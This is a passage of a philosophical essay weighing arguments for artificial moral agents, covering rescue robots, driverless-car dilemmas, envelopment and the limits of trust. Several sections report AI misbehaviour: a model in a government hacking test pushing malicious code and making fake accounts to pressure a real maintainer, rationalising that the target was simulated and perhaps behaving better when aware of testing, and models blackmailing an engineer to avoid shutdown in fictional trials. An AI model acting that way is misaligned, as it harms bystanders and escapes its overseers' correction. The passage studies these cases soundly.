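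In another situation, one person's safety conflicts with another's. A robotic triage nurse without enough medicine for everyone must choose who gets it, and an instruction to be safe doesn't determine that choice. The same is true of a car that can't avoid hitting someone but can choose whom.

In the remaining situation, safety conflicts with some other value. A robot designed only for safety might try to make a patient take every dose, whatever she wanted. Fabio Fossa imagines a woman whose illness has left her very weak but fully lucid, and who decides to stop eating. Her robot carer keeps feeding and hydrating her without physically injuring her. The robot has done nothing unsafe, but most people would say that something is wrong. Of the three cases, this one best supports Formosa and Ryan's argument, because better engineering does not remove the conflict between the woman's health and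 her decision.

The condition about handing over the decision weakens the case considerably, though, because situations that call for subtle judgement tend to leave time to ask a person. When a patient refuses a pill at breakfast, for example, there is usually time to ring a nurse. Situations too fast for that tend to provide little information on which to base a judgement. In a crash, a car has very little information about the people in front of it, so its designers can work out a rule in advance about as well as the car could reason on the spot.

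Some situations still meet the condition. A robot caring for a woman at home may have to decide many times a day whether to remind her again about her pills, or whether to tell her daughter about a skipped meal. Calling a nurse each time would defeat the purpose of having the robot and might betray a confidence. The case for a moral agent is strongest here, although most of the harms are small.

### Putting safety first

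Adam Poulsen would give one machine both a safe design and an ethical layer, with safety always taking priority. His example is an autonomous wheelchair with sensors that stop it when something is close. The wheelchair could also make an ethical decision to let an impatient user take over the speed and steering, because independence matters to her. If she is about to hit something, the wheelchair locks her out of the controls and goes back to driving itself.

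The ordering works well for the wheelchair because "safety" there means not colliding with things. It works less well if safety includes health, since the robot would then have to keep feeding Fossa's patient. It also conflicts with the Andersons' example. If safety measures always take priority, and one of them stops the robot from knocking people over, the robot will let the boy run into the road. Somebody has to decide which measures deserve absolute priority, and that is a moral decision, though the designers can make it before they sell the machine.

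Poulsen also claims that a robot sensitive to its user's values might reduce psychological harm, and eventually physical harm. He cites his own study of 102 participants, which found such a care robot acceptable and usable. This is evidence that people would like the robot, but not that it would prevent harm.

### Winfield's rescue robot

Winfield has built simple robots designed to prevent harm using a "consequence engine", which Nautilus' *Robots Show Us Who We Are* (2022) describes as a simulated internal model of the robot and its world. The robot uses the model to predict what would follow from each possible next action, then chooses accordingly.

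In his best-known experiment, Winfield wanted to implement Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. A guard robot shared an arena with figures that stood in for people and were moving toward a "hole". The guard could head off one figure in danger, but when two were in danger it could not save both, and in some trials it switched back and forth between them until both had fallen in.

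Reports of the experiment presented this as a robot facing an ethical dilemma. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *This “Ethical Trap” is for Roboticists, Not Robots*, concluded that it was misleading to suggest that the robot was making ethical decisions. In their view, a choice counts as an ethical decision only if it is part of a process by which the agent develops ethical expertise. That seems too strict, since it would rule out any machine with fixed principles, however well it applied them. But they are right that the publicity was overblown, because predicting who is about to fall into a hole is mostly physics.

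Their more important objection, which Formosa and Ryan quote, is that making the robot more capable would have solved its problem, and making it more ethical would not. This is clearly true of the dithering. A robot that picked one figure and stuck with it would have saved more of them, and so would a faster one. Formosa and Ryan answer that even the most capable robot will sometimes be unable to save everyone, and will then have to choose whom to save.

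### A worked example

A small calculation shows that both claims are correct. Suppose a robot stands midway between two people, 6 metres from each, and both will fall into a hole after *t* seconds. The robot must travel 6 metres to reach one of them and another 12 to reach the other. At *v* metres per second, it can save one person if *t* is at least 6/*v*, and both if *t* is at least 18/*v*. If *t* is between those two values, it has to leave one of them. If *t* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 seconds, the chances of each outcome are as follows.

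| Robot's speed | Can save nobody | Can save only one | Can save both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 m/s | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 m/s | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| 4 m/s | 5% | 10% | 85% |

From 1 metre per second upwards, doubling the robot's speed halves the share of emergencies in which it has to choose, but that share never reaches zero. The slowest robot never has to choose, because it cannot save anyone. A robot therefore needs some capability before it can face the dilemma, and further capability makes the dilemma rarer.

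An engineer might handle the remaining cases as ordinary safety engineering, by telling the robot to minimise expected injury, which requires deciding how bad different injuries are compared with each other. Suppose Ana has a 2% chance of dying if the robot leaves her, and Ben has an 80% chance of breaking a leg if it leaves him. Let *w* be the number of broken legs that are as bad as one death. Measured in broken legs, the expected harm is 0.02*w* from leaving Ana and 0.8 from leaving Ben, so the robot should go to Ana if *w* is more than 40 and to Ben if it is less. The engineer can't find the right value of *w* by testing the robot's motors or sensors.

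The rule contains a moral choice even when the injuries are the same. Suppose Ben and Ana will both die without help, and the robot's attempt would succeed 60% of the time with Ben but only 50% with Ana, because she uses a wheelchair and is harder to move. The rule sends the robot to Ben every time. Tossing a coin would give Ana an equal chance of being helped, but in a hundred such emergencies it would save about 55 people instead of 60. Someone who prefers the coin can accept these figures and still think that fairness justifies saving fewer people, though a utilitarian would disagree.

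So Formosa and Ryan are right that "just make it safe" leaves a moral question open, but the robot doesn't necessarily have to answer it. A committee could choose *w* years in advance and leave the robot only the arithmetic, much as the insulin machine that Cave and colleagues describe only applies a threshold. A robot that calculates with *w* might count as a crude explicit ethical agent, like the car that counts pedestrians, but it falls far short of the moral competence Scheutz had in mind.

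### How often driverless cars have to choose

Formosa and Ryan say driverless cars will face crashes in which they must choose whom to hit, but they do not say how often. Crash records are not much help in estimating this, because a dilemma depends partly on what the car would have hit otherwise, and the records show only what it did hit.

If driverless cars were no more dangerous than human drivers, a fleet covering a billion miles a year should expect fewer than ten crashes in which somebody would have died whichever way the car turned, and perhaps none. This is a rough ceiling, based on the death rate on American roads of about one person for every hundred million miles driven, or ten per billion. Such dilemmas can only be a fraction of fatal crashes, and probably a small one, since in many fatal crashes a sober driver at a reasonable speed could have stopped.

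Such dilemmas matter to the people in the road, but they are too rare to be a good reason for putting moral reasoning into every car. Rosas expects general-purpose machines to need ethics of their own, but he does not think cars do. He would have the law determine what a car does in a dilemma, so that the car only has to establish the facts. Another advantage is that citizens could debate the rule before anyone was hurt.

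A less dramatic version of the choice comes up on almost every journey. When a car overtakes a cyclist, the more room it leaves her, the closer it gets to oncoming traffic. Usually nobody is hurt, but over millions of overtakings the margin affects how injuries are divided between cyclists and people in cars. Whoever sets the margin is therefore weighing one group's safety against the other's. Driverless cars involve such trade-offs constantly, but engineers and regulators can settle them beforehand.

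### Whether a machine that can judge harm will avoid it

The argument from harm depends on an unstated premise, that a machine able to recognise harm will avoid causing it. This is true of a machine like Winfield's guard robot because it is designed so that the harm it predicts determines its action. But that design is easy to change. Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) describes a demonstration by Winfield's colleague Dieter Vanderelst, in which one small humanoid robot helped another that stood in for a person. A very simple change to the helper's logic made it compete with the stand-in or behave aggressively towards it. A robot has to predict harm to prevent it, and it can use the same prediction just as well to cause the harm.

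In a large language model, no programmer writes the connection between ethical assessment and action. A model will assess the ethics of an action if asked, and it will act if given a task, but nothing in the basic design requires it to make the assessment before it acts. Developers try to instil the connection through training, but an incident in July 2026 suggests that they do not always succeed.

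The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring the hacking skills of several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that internet access was deliberately on and the usual safeguards against misuse were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst of these, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code.

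AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted, but Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The model had a moral vocabulary. In *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, Constantin (2026) quotes it telling the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair".

The model may simply have mistaken a real person for a fictional one, since its written reasoning during the run described its targets as simulated characters in the exercise. If so, it misjudged the facts, and we can learn little from the incident about the gap between judging and acting.

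Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation for AISI. They replayed the incident in an offline simulation, adding up to sixteen pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue the task, and in others they stopped it and asked about the situation. When asked, with about four additions, the model answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. When allowed to continue, it still attacked in every run they observed, even with all sixteen. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

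Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. They left out OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for its results to mean much.

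The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. Among the runs in which a model attacked, 11% to 57% included explicit reasoning about real-world harm, depending on the model. In many runs, then, the written reasoning didn't explicitly address harm at all, so it gave no sign that the model had weighed the harm and disregarded it.

When it did come up, the reasoning was often bad. Mythos 5 treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although plenty of human programmers use them. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled fifteen types of clearly invalid justification for concluding that the maintainer was simulated, and found none for the opposite conclusion. Random mistakes should have gone both ways, so the researchers suspect something like motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the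 task.

This is strong evidence against the hidden premise, at least for language models. Advocates of the argument from harm tend to treat moral competence as a single ability. Mythos 5 could usually judge the attack correctly when asked, but it did not reliably do so unprompted during a difficult task, or act on its judgment. A machine's correct answers to moral questions are therefore weak evidence that it will act well.

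A model that can reason about ethics may even be harder to supervise, because it can produce a plausible excuse for its actions, which a machine that knows nothing of ethics cannot do. Järviniemi and colleagues mention an earlier incident involving Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that its own monitoring system would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made its actions look justified.

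A defender of AMAs could reply that better training will close the gap, and newer Claude models did attack less in these tests. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this reflects better training or greater awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness may explain part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5, the model that did best. If so, that part might not carry over to situations the model takes to be real.

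AISI responded to the incident largely with the kind of measures that van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend. It strengthened the barriers around its tests and the monitoring inside them, on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. It also investigated the model's alignment but did not rely on it. This fits Poulsen's view that safe design comes first, and that moral judgement can add to it but never replace it. However, the owners of a test network can close it off from the world, which is much harder to do with a car or a care robot that has to work among people.

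## Complexity: acting well in situations the designers did not foresee

A care robot in a family's home will sooner or later meet something its designers never thought about. According to the argument from complexity, it will then need moral judgement of its own. The version that van Wynsberghe and Robbins attack comes from Allen and colleagues, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers cannot list every situation that a versatile machine will meet in an open setting.
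2. So they cannot decide in advance what it should do in each one.
3. Some of those situations will matter morally.
4. So the machine needs a general capacity to judge its options, which it can apply to situations nobody scripted.

Allen and colleagues add that hundreds of engineers, often at different companies, work on separate components of a machine, and perhaps nobody understands how the finished system will respond to new inputs. They say a machine has "bounded morality" if it only obeys constraints its designers thought of. Such a machine behaves inoffensively until it meets a situation the designers did not predict.

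Wallach accepts, in Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, that the designers of a simple application can anticipate every situation it will encounter. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen uses the term "operational morality" for cases where designers decide the acceptable behaviour beforehand, which suits closed settings with few options. For open settings he wants "functional morality", where the machine itself detects what is ethically relevant and chooses accordingly.

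However, the argument mixes two kinds of unpredictability. Designers may not know what situations the machine will face, and they may not know what the machine will do, because its parts interact in ways nobody understands. Moral judgement might help with the first problem, but it is a poor solution to the second, since the moral software adds another part that interacts with the rest. The software would help most as a final check that can veto whatever the other parts propose, which is roughly how Arkin's Ethical Governor works.

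### How many rules would be enough

Suppose a care robot describes each situation by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the patient is awake, whether she is in pain and whether a relative is in the room. That gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible situations. A team that wrote one rule a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost nine years to cover them all, and each extra feature would double the work.

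This number makes the problem look worse than it is, because a rule need not mention every feature. "Never give medicine to a sleeping patient" mentions only one feature but covers half the table. Rules will conflict, but if every conflict is between two features, there are only 190 pairs to rank (20 × 19 ÷ 2), which a committee could do in a few weeks. The designers need the full table only if any combination of features might change the verdict. Jonathan Dancy, who objected to the goal of building machines that follow principles, holds something like this view of morality, but moral philosophers have not settled the question.

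*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) presents a prototype that takes the compact approach. A simulated robot has to deliver a parcel across a narrow bridge, where it may knock people into the river. It learns rules that link a morally relevant fact to an obligation. For example, if someone is in the water, it must rescue them, and if someone is on the bridge, it must not push them off. A "moral judge", who represents the people responsible for the robot, corrects its mistakes and teaches it which obligation comes first when it cannot meet both. The robot then applies these rules wherever the same facts recur.

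The example also shows problems that a short list of rules does not solve. Until the judge corrects it, the robot walks past a drowning person because it has not learned that a person in the water is a reason to act. The correction would not help much if the robot could not tell a person from a floating log. The hard part of the complexity argument is the twenty-first feature, which nobody thought to include, because the robot will treat two situations that differ only in that feature as the same.

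### Restricting the setting instead

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that people can limit where a complex machine works. Their example is AlphaGo, Google's program for playing the board game Go. Its designers may have no idea what move it will make next, but nobody worries, because it can only place a stone on a board.

Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, turns this answer into a general requirement. In robotics, an envelope is the space a robot can reach. Luciano Floridi had extended the idea to the surroundings that let a simple machine succeed, and used it to explain which machines work. A humanoid robot that washed dishes would have to work around people and avoid mistaking a tablet computer for a plate. A dishwasher does the job inside a closed box, where neither problem comes up. Robbins goes further than Floridi and uses envelopment to decide which machines are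 acceptable.

To envelop a machine, on his account, people must know its training data, inputs, function, outputs and boundaries, but they don't need to know how it reaches its decisions. For example, if a program takes a picture of a mole and classifies it as malignant or harmless, doctors can measure how often it is right. If they also know that its training pictures came mostly from fair-skinned patients, they know not to trust it on darker skin until someone has tested it there.

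People can restrict either a machine's inputs or its outputs. Robbins observes that AlphaGo would still make only legal Go moves even if it took in live footage from security cameras. A driverless car has neither protection, because almost anything can appear on a road and a wrong turn can kill. Full envelopment would mean closing roads to pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, and installing signs that transmit signals to the cars. Robbins recognises that such an envelope may be too costly or may itself be bad for people, and concludes that using the machine would then be unethical.

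Formosa and Ryan reply that confining driverless cars to closed zones, or envelopes, could make people less safe, because human drivers, whom they consider more dangerous, would remain on the roads everywhere else. They also point out that unexpected things can still happen inside an envelope. A car may break down in front of another, or a person or an animal may get past the fence.

The objection about cost is serious because Robbins judges the machine without giving much weight to what it would replace. He does make the comparison for a robot that decides which patients a hospital sees first. He concedes that it might do less harm than human staff, but says that establishing this would be next to impossible, especially before anyone used it. That is a good reason for caution about triage, but a weaker one for caution about self-driving cars, since a company can put a few on the road with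 a human ready to take over, and count the crashes.

Leaks matter less than Formosa and Ryan suggest. If someone opens a dishwasher mid-cycle, it switches off, which takes no moral judgement. A leak calls for moral judgement only when stopping is dangerous, as it is for a car in the fast lane or a robot halfway through lifting a patient out of the bath. The complexity argument is strongest for machines like these, which can do serious harm and have no safe way to stop.

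Robbins accepts that his requirement would exclude general-purpose AI. In 2019 he set this objection aside because such AI was "not even on the horizon", and he compared discussing its ethics to discussing the ethics of eating unicorn meat. That reply no longer works because companies now sell language models that act as agents for almost any purpose. These models fail most of the conditions that the mole program meets.

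| What people need to know | Program that classifies moles | Language model acting as a general-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Labelled pictures of moles | More text than anyone could read, much of it undisclosed |
| Inputs | One picture | Any text or image, including web pages written by strangers |
| Function | Sorting moles | Whatever the user asks for |
| Outputs | "Malignant" or "not malignant" | Any text, and any action its tools allow |
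| Boundaries | The clinic's software | Whatever files, accounts and websites its owner opens to it |

The boundaries are the easiest of these to control. An owner can give the agent access to one folder and no internet connection, and if these limits hold, its mistakes will affect only that folder. But people want a general-purpose agent for the range of things it can do, so each restriction makes it less useful.

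### Whether unpredictability is the problem

Alejandro Rosas draws a different lesson from AlphaGo in the joint reply by Poulsen and colleagues. The program is unpredictable but needs no ethics, so unpredictability alone cannot be why a machine would need them. Rosas again thinks that a machine needs ethics when it has broad knowledge and is also free to act, and he considers it unwise to build such a machine without teaching it that harm is bad. If its makers stopped it from learning moral rules, he expects it would protect itself and ignore the harm to others. They could instead prevent it from acting at all, but he doubts that this is feasible or even safe.

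This improves on the original argument because it explains why AlphaGo is exempt and a general-purpose robot is not. It also lets Rosas deny that unpredictability rules out trust, since he thinks the dangerous kind comes from knowledge without moral direction. But he assumes that the machine would look after itself as an animal does. A machine's goals come from its makers and its training, and they need not include self-protection, although it might protect itself to finish a task. The choice between free action and none is also too stark, because an owner can restrict a knowledgeable agent to a few actions.

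Winfield rejects complexity as a special reason for building moral machines. The real world is unpredictable, especially with people in it, so all robots behave more or less unpredictably. He adds that moral machines would need tougher testing than other robots before anyone certified them as safe, and closer oversight afterwards. The need for tougher testing is a problem for the complexity argument, because testing usually means trying a machine in the situations it will meet, and testers cannot list those situations if designers cannot.

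People are unpredictable too, yet they routinely hold moral roles. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that society locks up people who do serious harm, and that most of us assume a stranger will not hurt us on purpose. Erica Neely calls this a double standard and asks why we may not assume the same of a complex moral machine. The obvious answer is that nobody has comparable experience with a new machine. Most adults have dealt with thousands of strangers and have a fair idea of how one would behave in a fire or a flood, even if they have never been in either.

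### Whether moral training carries over

Designers who give a machine a general moral capacity therefore still face uncertainty. They no longer have to know what situations it will meet, but they do have to know how its moral training will apply in them. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson are optimistic. In the joint reply they write that a learned principle "ideally can ensure" ethical behaviour in unanticipated situations, and that they have observed this in their own projects, though those projects dealt with a few duties in narrow domains. Allen and colleagues were more doubtful in 2006. They noted that bringing up children is an unreliable way of producing moral adults, and asked why training machines should be more reliable.

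Ordinary testing cannot settle how well a machine will act in the unforeseen situations that the complexity argument is about. If a machine passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. But that figure applies only to situations drawn from the same pool as the trials, and the unforeseen ones come from outside it.

In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which sets out how Claude should behave and why. Anthropic acknowledges there that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to talk a model out of. It still mostly prefers judgement, partly because, as the complexity argument holds, rules fail to anticipate every situation and can defeat their own purpose when followed rigidly.

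Its other reason is that training Claude to follow a narrow rule could affect its behaviour elsewhere. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help when someone raised an emotional subject, even when that was no use to the person, Anthropic fears it might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to. The constitution does keep a few absolute rules for cases where a mistake would be catastrophic, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction. These are all prohibitions, so Claude can obey every one of them at once by declining. Rules work best here because the designers can decide the right response in advance, as they can for the dishwasher.

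Anthropic has also studied how moral training carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started from the finding that models from several companies had sometimes taken drastic action in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials, according to an Anthropic post that skybrian quotes in *Teaching Claude why*.

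One remedy is to train a model on good responses to similar dilemmas. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports an experiment in which training on responses that only showed the right behaviour cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included ethical deliberation, the rate fell to 3%.

Another experiment is more informative, because the training looked much less like the test. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise human users who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The user faced the dilemma, and nobody was threatening the AI. The model's own misbehaviour in the test still fell to about zero. By Clauday's account, 3 million tokens (short pieces of text, often words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens modelled on the test itself. Training on the test-like cases also had a narrower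 effect, improving the test score but not the results of separate audits.

These results are good evidence that training on reasons can generalize further than training on examples, which the complexity argument depends on. But the models generalized only modestly, from advising someone about a dilemma to facing one. Both are text exercises with a fairly obvious ethical question, and an agent in the middle of a long technical task may get no such cue. Two months after the paper appeared, Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer, which is somewhat similar to blackmail. In the same month, Anthropic published four new case studies in which models from several developers misbehaved, including by sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

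The effects of good training may also wear off. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that reduced misbehaviour in other models, but notes that the study did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Some moral training carries over to new situations better than other training, and so far developers mostly find out which by trying it. This weakens the complexity argument considerably, because a designer who cannot foresee the situations needs to know beforehand that the training will hold in them. Rules would not necessarily do better, since they may give no answer or a foolish one in a situation nobody foresaw. Where a machine cannot safely stop, imperfect judgement may still be the best option.

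### Planning for the machine to get it wrong

Robots that keep learning after they are sold are the hardest case. *Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the uncertainties designers usually deal with from true unknowns. An engineer who is unsure how often a gripper will slip can measure it. But when a robot sets itself new things to learn, nobody knows at the design stage what it will learn, what people will use it for, or how its presence will change the place where it works.

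Van Lier and colleagues do not think it is feasible to make such robots into moral agents. A moral agent, as they define it, chooses to follow moral standards and can answer for its failures. That may require something like consciousness, which nobody knows how to build, and a machine that had it might not share our values. Teaching values to an ordinary robot avoids the need for consciousness, but someone has to choose the values, settle conflicts between them and keep up as they change. The robot may also fail to learn all the exceptions. Misalignment, in which a machine acts against the values people want it to follow, will therefore keep occurring, and van Lier and colleagues would rather ask when it is acceptable.

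They compare the task to building a playground. Some children will fall, so the builder keeps the climbing frames low and the ground soft. The remaining risk is acceptable if it is limited, justified and open to reassessment. Limiting it means bounding the harm, considering who is exposed and whether the damage can be undone. Justifying it means looking at who bears it, so a small risk may still be unacceptable if it all falls on care workers who had no say. The risk needs reassessing because conditions change. Hotter summers, for example, can make a metal slide dangerous.

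The proposal is to introduce a robot in stages. Its developers first make sure that its appearance gives people a fair idea of what it can do. Experts then decide where it may work, and may envelop the setting (adapt it to the robot) if the robot is the best option for the job. The robot then learns in an organisation such as a museum or a hospital, under several overseers who phase out unwanted behaviour. It may enter private homes only after this stage, and there it must keep to the kinds of behaviour the overseers have approved. The approach is modelled on how people live with animals. A dog's owner knows roughly what it can and cannot do, even though it does not share the owner's values.

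The case against moral agents is weaker than it looks because it applies to what Moor calls full ethical agents. Allen and colleagues asked only for a machine that detects moral considerations and acts on them, whether or not it is conscious. Such a machine would be imperfect because values are difficult to teach, but it could still be useful, and moral judgement could be one way to reduce the risk.

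The proposal to limit harm is more convincing, at least for machines with bodies. A robot too weak to break a bone will not break one, whatever it learns, and AlphaGo's harmless outputs provide the same protection. Software with internet access has no comparable limit, and van Lier and colleagues leave systems based on language models to future work. The comparison with dogs is also limited, because people have lived with dogs for thousands of years and a dog cannot gain a new ability overnight through a software update.

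The last stage also brings back the original problem. Overseers in a hospital can approve the behaviour they have seen, but in a home the robot will face situations that never came up on the ward. Suppose they approved of the robot fetching a nurse whenever a patient seemed confused. At home there is no nurse, and the only other person there may be a neighbour the patient doesn't want to know about her illness. To stay within the approved behaviour, the robot has to work out what fetching the nurse was for, and whether telling the neighbour would serve the same purpose.

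## Whether moral machines would earn public trust

Advocates of the argument from trust argue that people worry about machines that act on their own, and would worry less if the machines had moral competence. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite the machine ethicist Vincent Wiegel, who gave "increasing our trust and confidence" in autonomous agents as one of two purposes for building AMAs. They also cite the Andersons, who thought machine ethics was a more realistic response to these fears than stopping development of the machines.

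The claim treats three questions as one: whether people will accept a machine, whether they should accept it, and whether it deserves their trust. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins separate the first two with the example of smartphones. People accept apps that track their location, but that does not make the tracking acceptable. Adam Poulsen objects that the example assumes someone will use the technology for bad ends, but the distinction matters even when everyone means well. Suppose a care home buys a robot to bathe its residents. The residents may accept it because the home is short of staff and would otherwise offer fewer baths. The robot may also deserve their trust, if it is gentle and never drops anyone. Using it could still be wrong if bath time was the only part of the day when another person talked to them.

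The advocates' claim is mainly about whether people would accept a moral machine, but acceptance is only beneficial if the machine is trustworthy. If it is unreliable, increasing people's trust in it will expose them to more harm.

### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by noting that we feel betrayed when someone we trusted lets us down, but merely disappointed when something we only relied on does. Her example was Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who could use his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them without betraying them.

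Only something that could have meant well by us, and did not, can betray us. Judith Simon, another philosopher whom van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite, observes that people do not usually think of inanimate objects as having intentions, and concludes that we rely on technical systems rather than trust them. On this view, anyone who promises public trust in a machine, in the strict sense of trust, must first show that a machine can mean well.

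Formosa and Ryan reply that people do blame robots and hold them responsible, so people can also trust robots and feel let down by them. This is a plausible description of how people react, but people also get angry at printers without thinking the printer owed them anything. Someone who feels betrayed by a machine expected something of it, but the expectation may not have been reasonable.

Perhaps the public only needs to be able to rely on these machines. A man with a pacemaker relies on it to stay alive without caring whether it has any goodwill toward him. But if reliance is the goal, moral competence helps only by making the machine behave better, and the arguments from harm and complexity already claim that it does. The argument from trust then adds only that people would notice the improvement and respond to it.

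### The algorithm, the designer or the process

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether machine ethicists want the public to trust the algorithm, its designers, or the development process. For the algorithm, they follow Simon in saying that someone must open the black box so people can examine how it works, what its developers decided, and what the alternatives were. Designers need a public code of conduct, and the development process needs standards and certificates. Fairtrade certification works this way, since shoppers trust the label without having seen the farm.

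Nobody in the joint reply by Poulsen and colleagues objects to the demand for transparency. Ben Byford adds that when people lose trust in an algorithm, they have often really lost trust in the intentions behind it. Erica Neely doubts that the public has to choose a single thing to trust. When we trust a person, she says, we are probably trusting both their moral code and the upbringing that shaped it. With an advanced machine, we would want to know who made it and why, what they programmed it to do, and how far it can change itself.

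Neely is probably right that people would consider all of these. But trust in designers or in a process does not require an AMA. Lawnmower makers can follow a code of conduct, and an inspector can certify a lift that has no moral reasoning. If public trust comes from honest manufacturers and competent inspectors, an ordinary safe machine can earn it too. The case for AMAs therefore depends on trust in the algorithm.

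The Andersons have the best answer on public trust. Their machines act on an explicit ethical principle, which the builders can cite to justify what a machine did. Anyone who doubts a clause of the principle can look up the cases the machine learned it from, and ethicists agree on all of those cases. Builders cannot justify a machine's actions this way if the machine represents no moral considerations.

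Large language models offer much less. Brophy acknowledges that they often construct an explanation after making a decision, and that it may not reflect how they made it. He would settle for "partial transparency" and accept what he calls "sound confabulation", in which the model gives an intelligible and morally well-grounded reason whether or not that reason caused the decision. Such a reason may be enough to judge whether an action was defensible, but it is a poor basis for trust, because people can't predict what the machine will do next from a reason that played no part in its decision.

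Alan Winfield wants all robots to be able to explain themselves, whether or not they are AMAs. An elderly woman should be able to ask her care robot why it just did something, or what it would do if she fell. Its answers would help her predict its behaviour, and if it kept doing what she expected, she might come to trust it. Winfield doubts that her trust would have much to do with the robot's ethics. A robot that follows a fixed rule can answer her questions at least as well as one that reasons, and perhaps better, because its rule does not change and its answer about the fall will stay true.

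### Trusting a machine nobody can predict

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also accuse machine ethicists of inconsistency. Advocates of the complexity argument say robots need moral competence because nobody can predict what they will do, yet advocates of the trust argument ask the public to trust these same robots. The critics concede that we sometimes trust unpredictable people, but ask how much unpredictability the public is supposed to tolerate.

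This is not a real contradiction, because trust requires only some kinds of predictability. A woman can trust a neighbour with her keys because she can predict that he will not sell her furniture, even though she cannot predict what he will do if a pipe bursts.

Alejandro Rosas's reply relies on a similar distinction. He considers only one kind of unpredictability dangerous, and he thinks moral direction would remove it. He would guide a machine's moral learning as parents guide a child's. He might also hard-wire some constraints, so that the machine has the capacity for impartial morality that humans are born with but not their inborn selfish bias. Neely points out that people are neither transparent nor perfectly consistent, and that we trust them "because of what they do most of the time". She thinks anyone who demands perfection from machines will probably never trust them. Brophy would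 replace strict predictability with "moral concordance", which lets a machine's responses vary as long as they consistently fit widely accepted moral principles.

These replies answer the charge of inconsistency, but advocates still have the difficult task of showing that a machine will stay within moral limits in situations nobody foresaw. Developers now find out largely by trial and error how far moral training carries over to such situations. Behaving morally "most of the time" is also too low a standard for some jobs, such as childcare.

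Formosa and Ryan use a more detailed account of trust by Heather Roff and David Danks, who distinguish two dimensions. One is confidence that something will behave as expected, as when a driver trusts the car to start. The other depends on understanding why someone acts, as when a woman trusts a friend to help because the friend cares about her.

Moral autonomy can reduce trust based on a machine's predictability while increasing trust based on understanding its principles. An ordinary bomb explodes unless it malfunctions, but an autonomous weapon with ethical constraints might not explode if it detects a child nearby. The weapon is therefore harder for its user to predict, but someone who knows its principles can understand why it did not explode.

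The effect on trust also differs from one member of the public to another. The child's parents want to predict only whether the weapon will kill their child, so they may find the constrained weapon more predictable. A care robot that keeps a patient's secrets may gain her trust but lose her daughter's.

Formosa and Ryan add that a moral machine might deceive people for moral reasons, for example to get a patient with dementia to take her medicine, which would make it less trustworthy. They conclude that trust counts neither for nor against AMAs in general, because trust depends so much on how people design and use them, including whether users get training and enough time with the machine. This seems right, but it means trust is no longer a general reason for building AMAs.

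### What people think of a machine's moral advice

Most of the experiments are about machines that give moral advice or explain moral judgements, rather than machines that act. In these experiments, people tend to admire the machine's moral writing when they don't know a machine wrote it, and to trust it less when they do.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, was or was not wrong. An undergraduate wrote one passage in each pair, and GPT-4, a leading model at the time, wrote the other. Before participants learned that a computer was involved, they rated the writer of GPT-4's passages as more virtuous, intelligent, fair and trustworthy.

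The effect on overall quality was large by the usual measure (*r* = 0.64), but this measure reflects how consistently participants favoured the computer, and their preference was modest. On a scale from −10 (always choosing the human as more trustworthy) to +10 (always choosing the computer), the average was about 1.5. Style may explain part of the preference. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, and about 70% of participants later said the two sources differed in length. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style.

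Aharoni and colleagues then revealed that a computer had produced one passage in each pair. Eighty percent of participants identified the computer's passages more than half the time. Participants' willingness to consider asking a chatbot for moral advice averaged 2.4 on a five-point scale, where 3 meant "somewhat".
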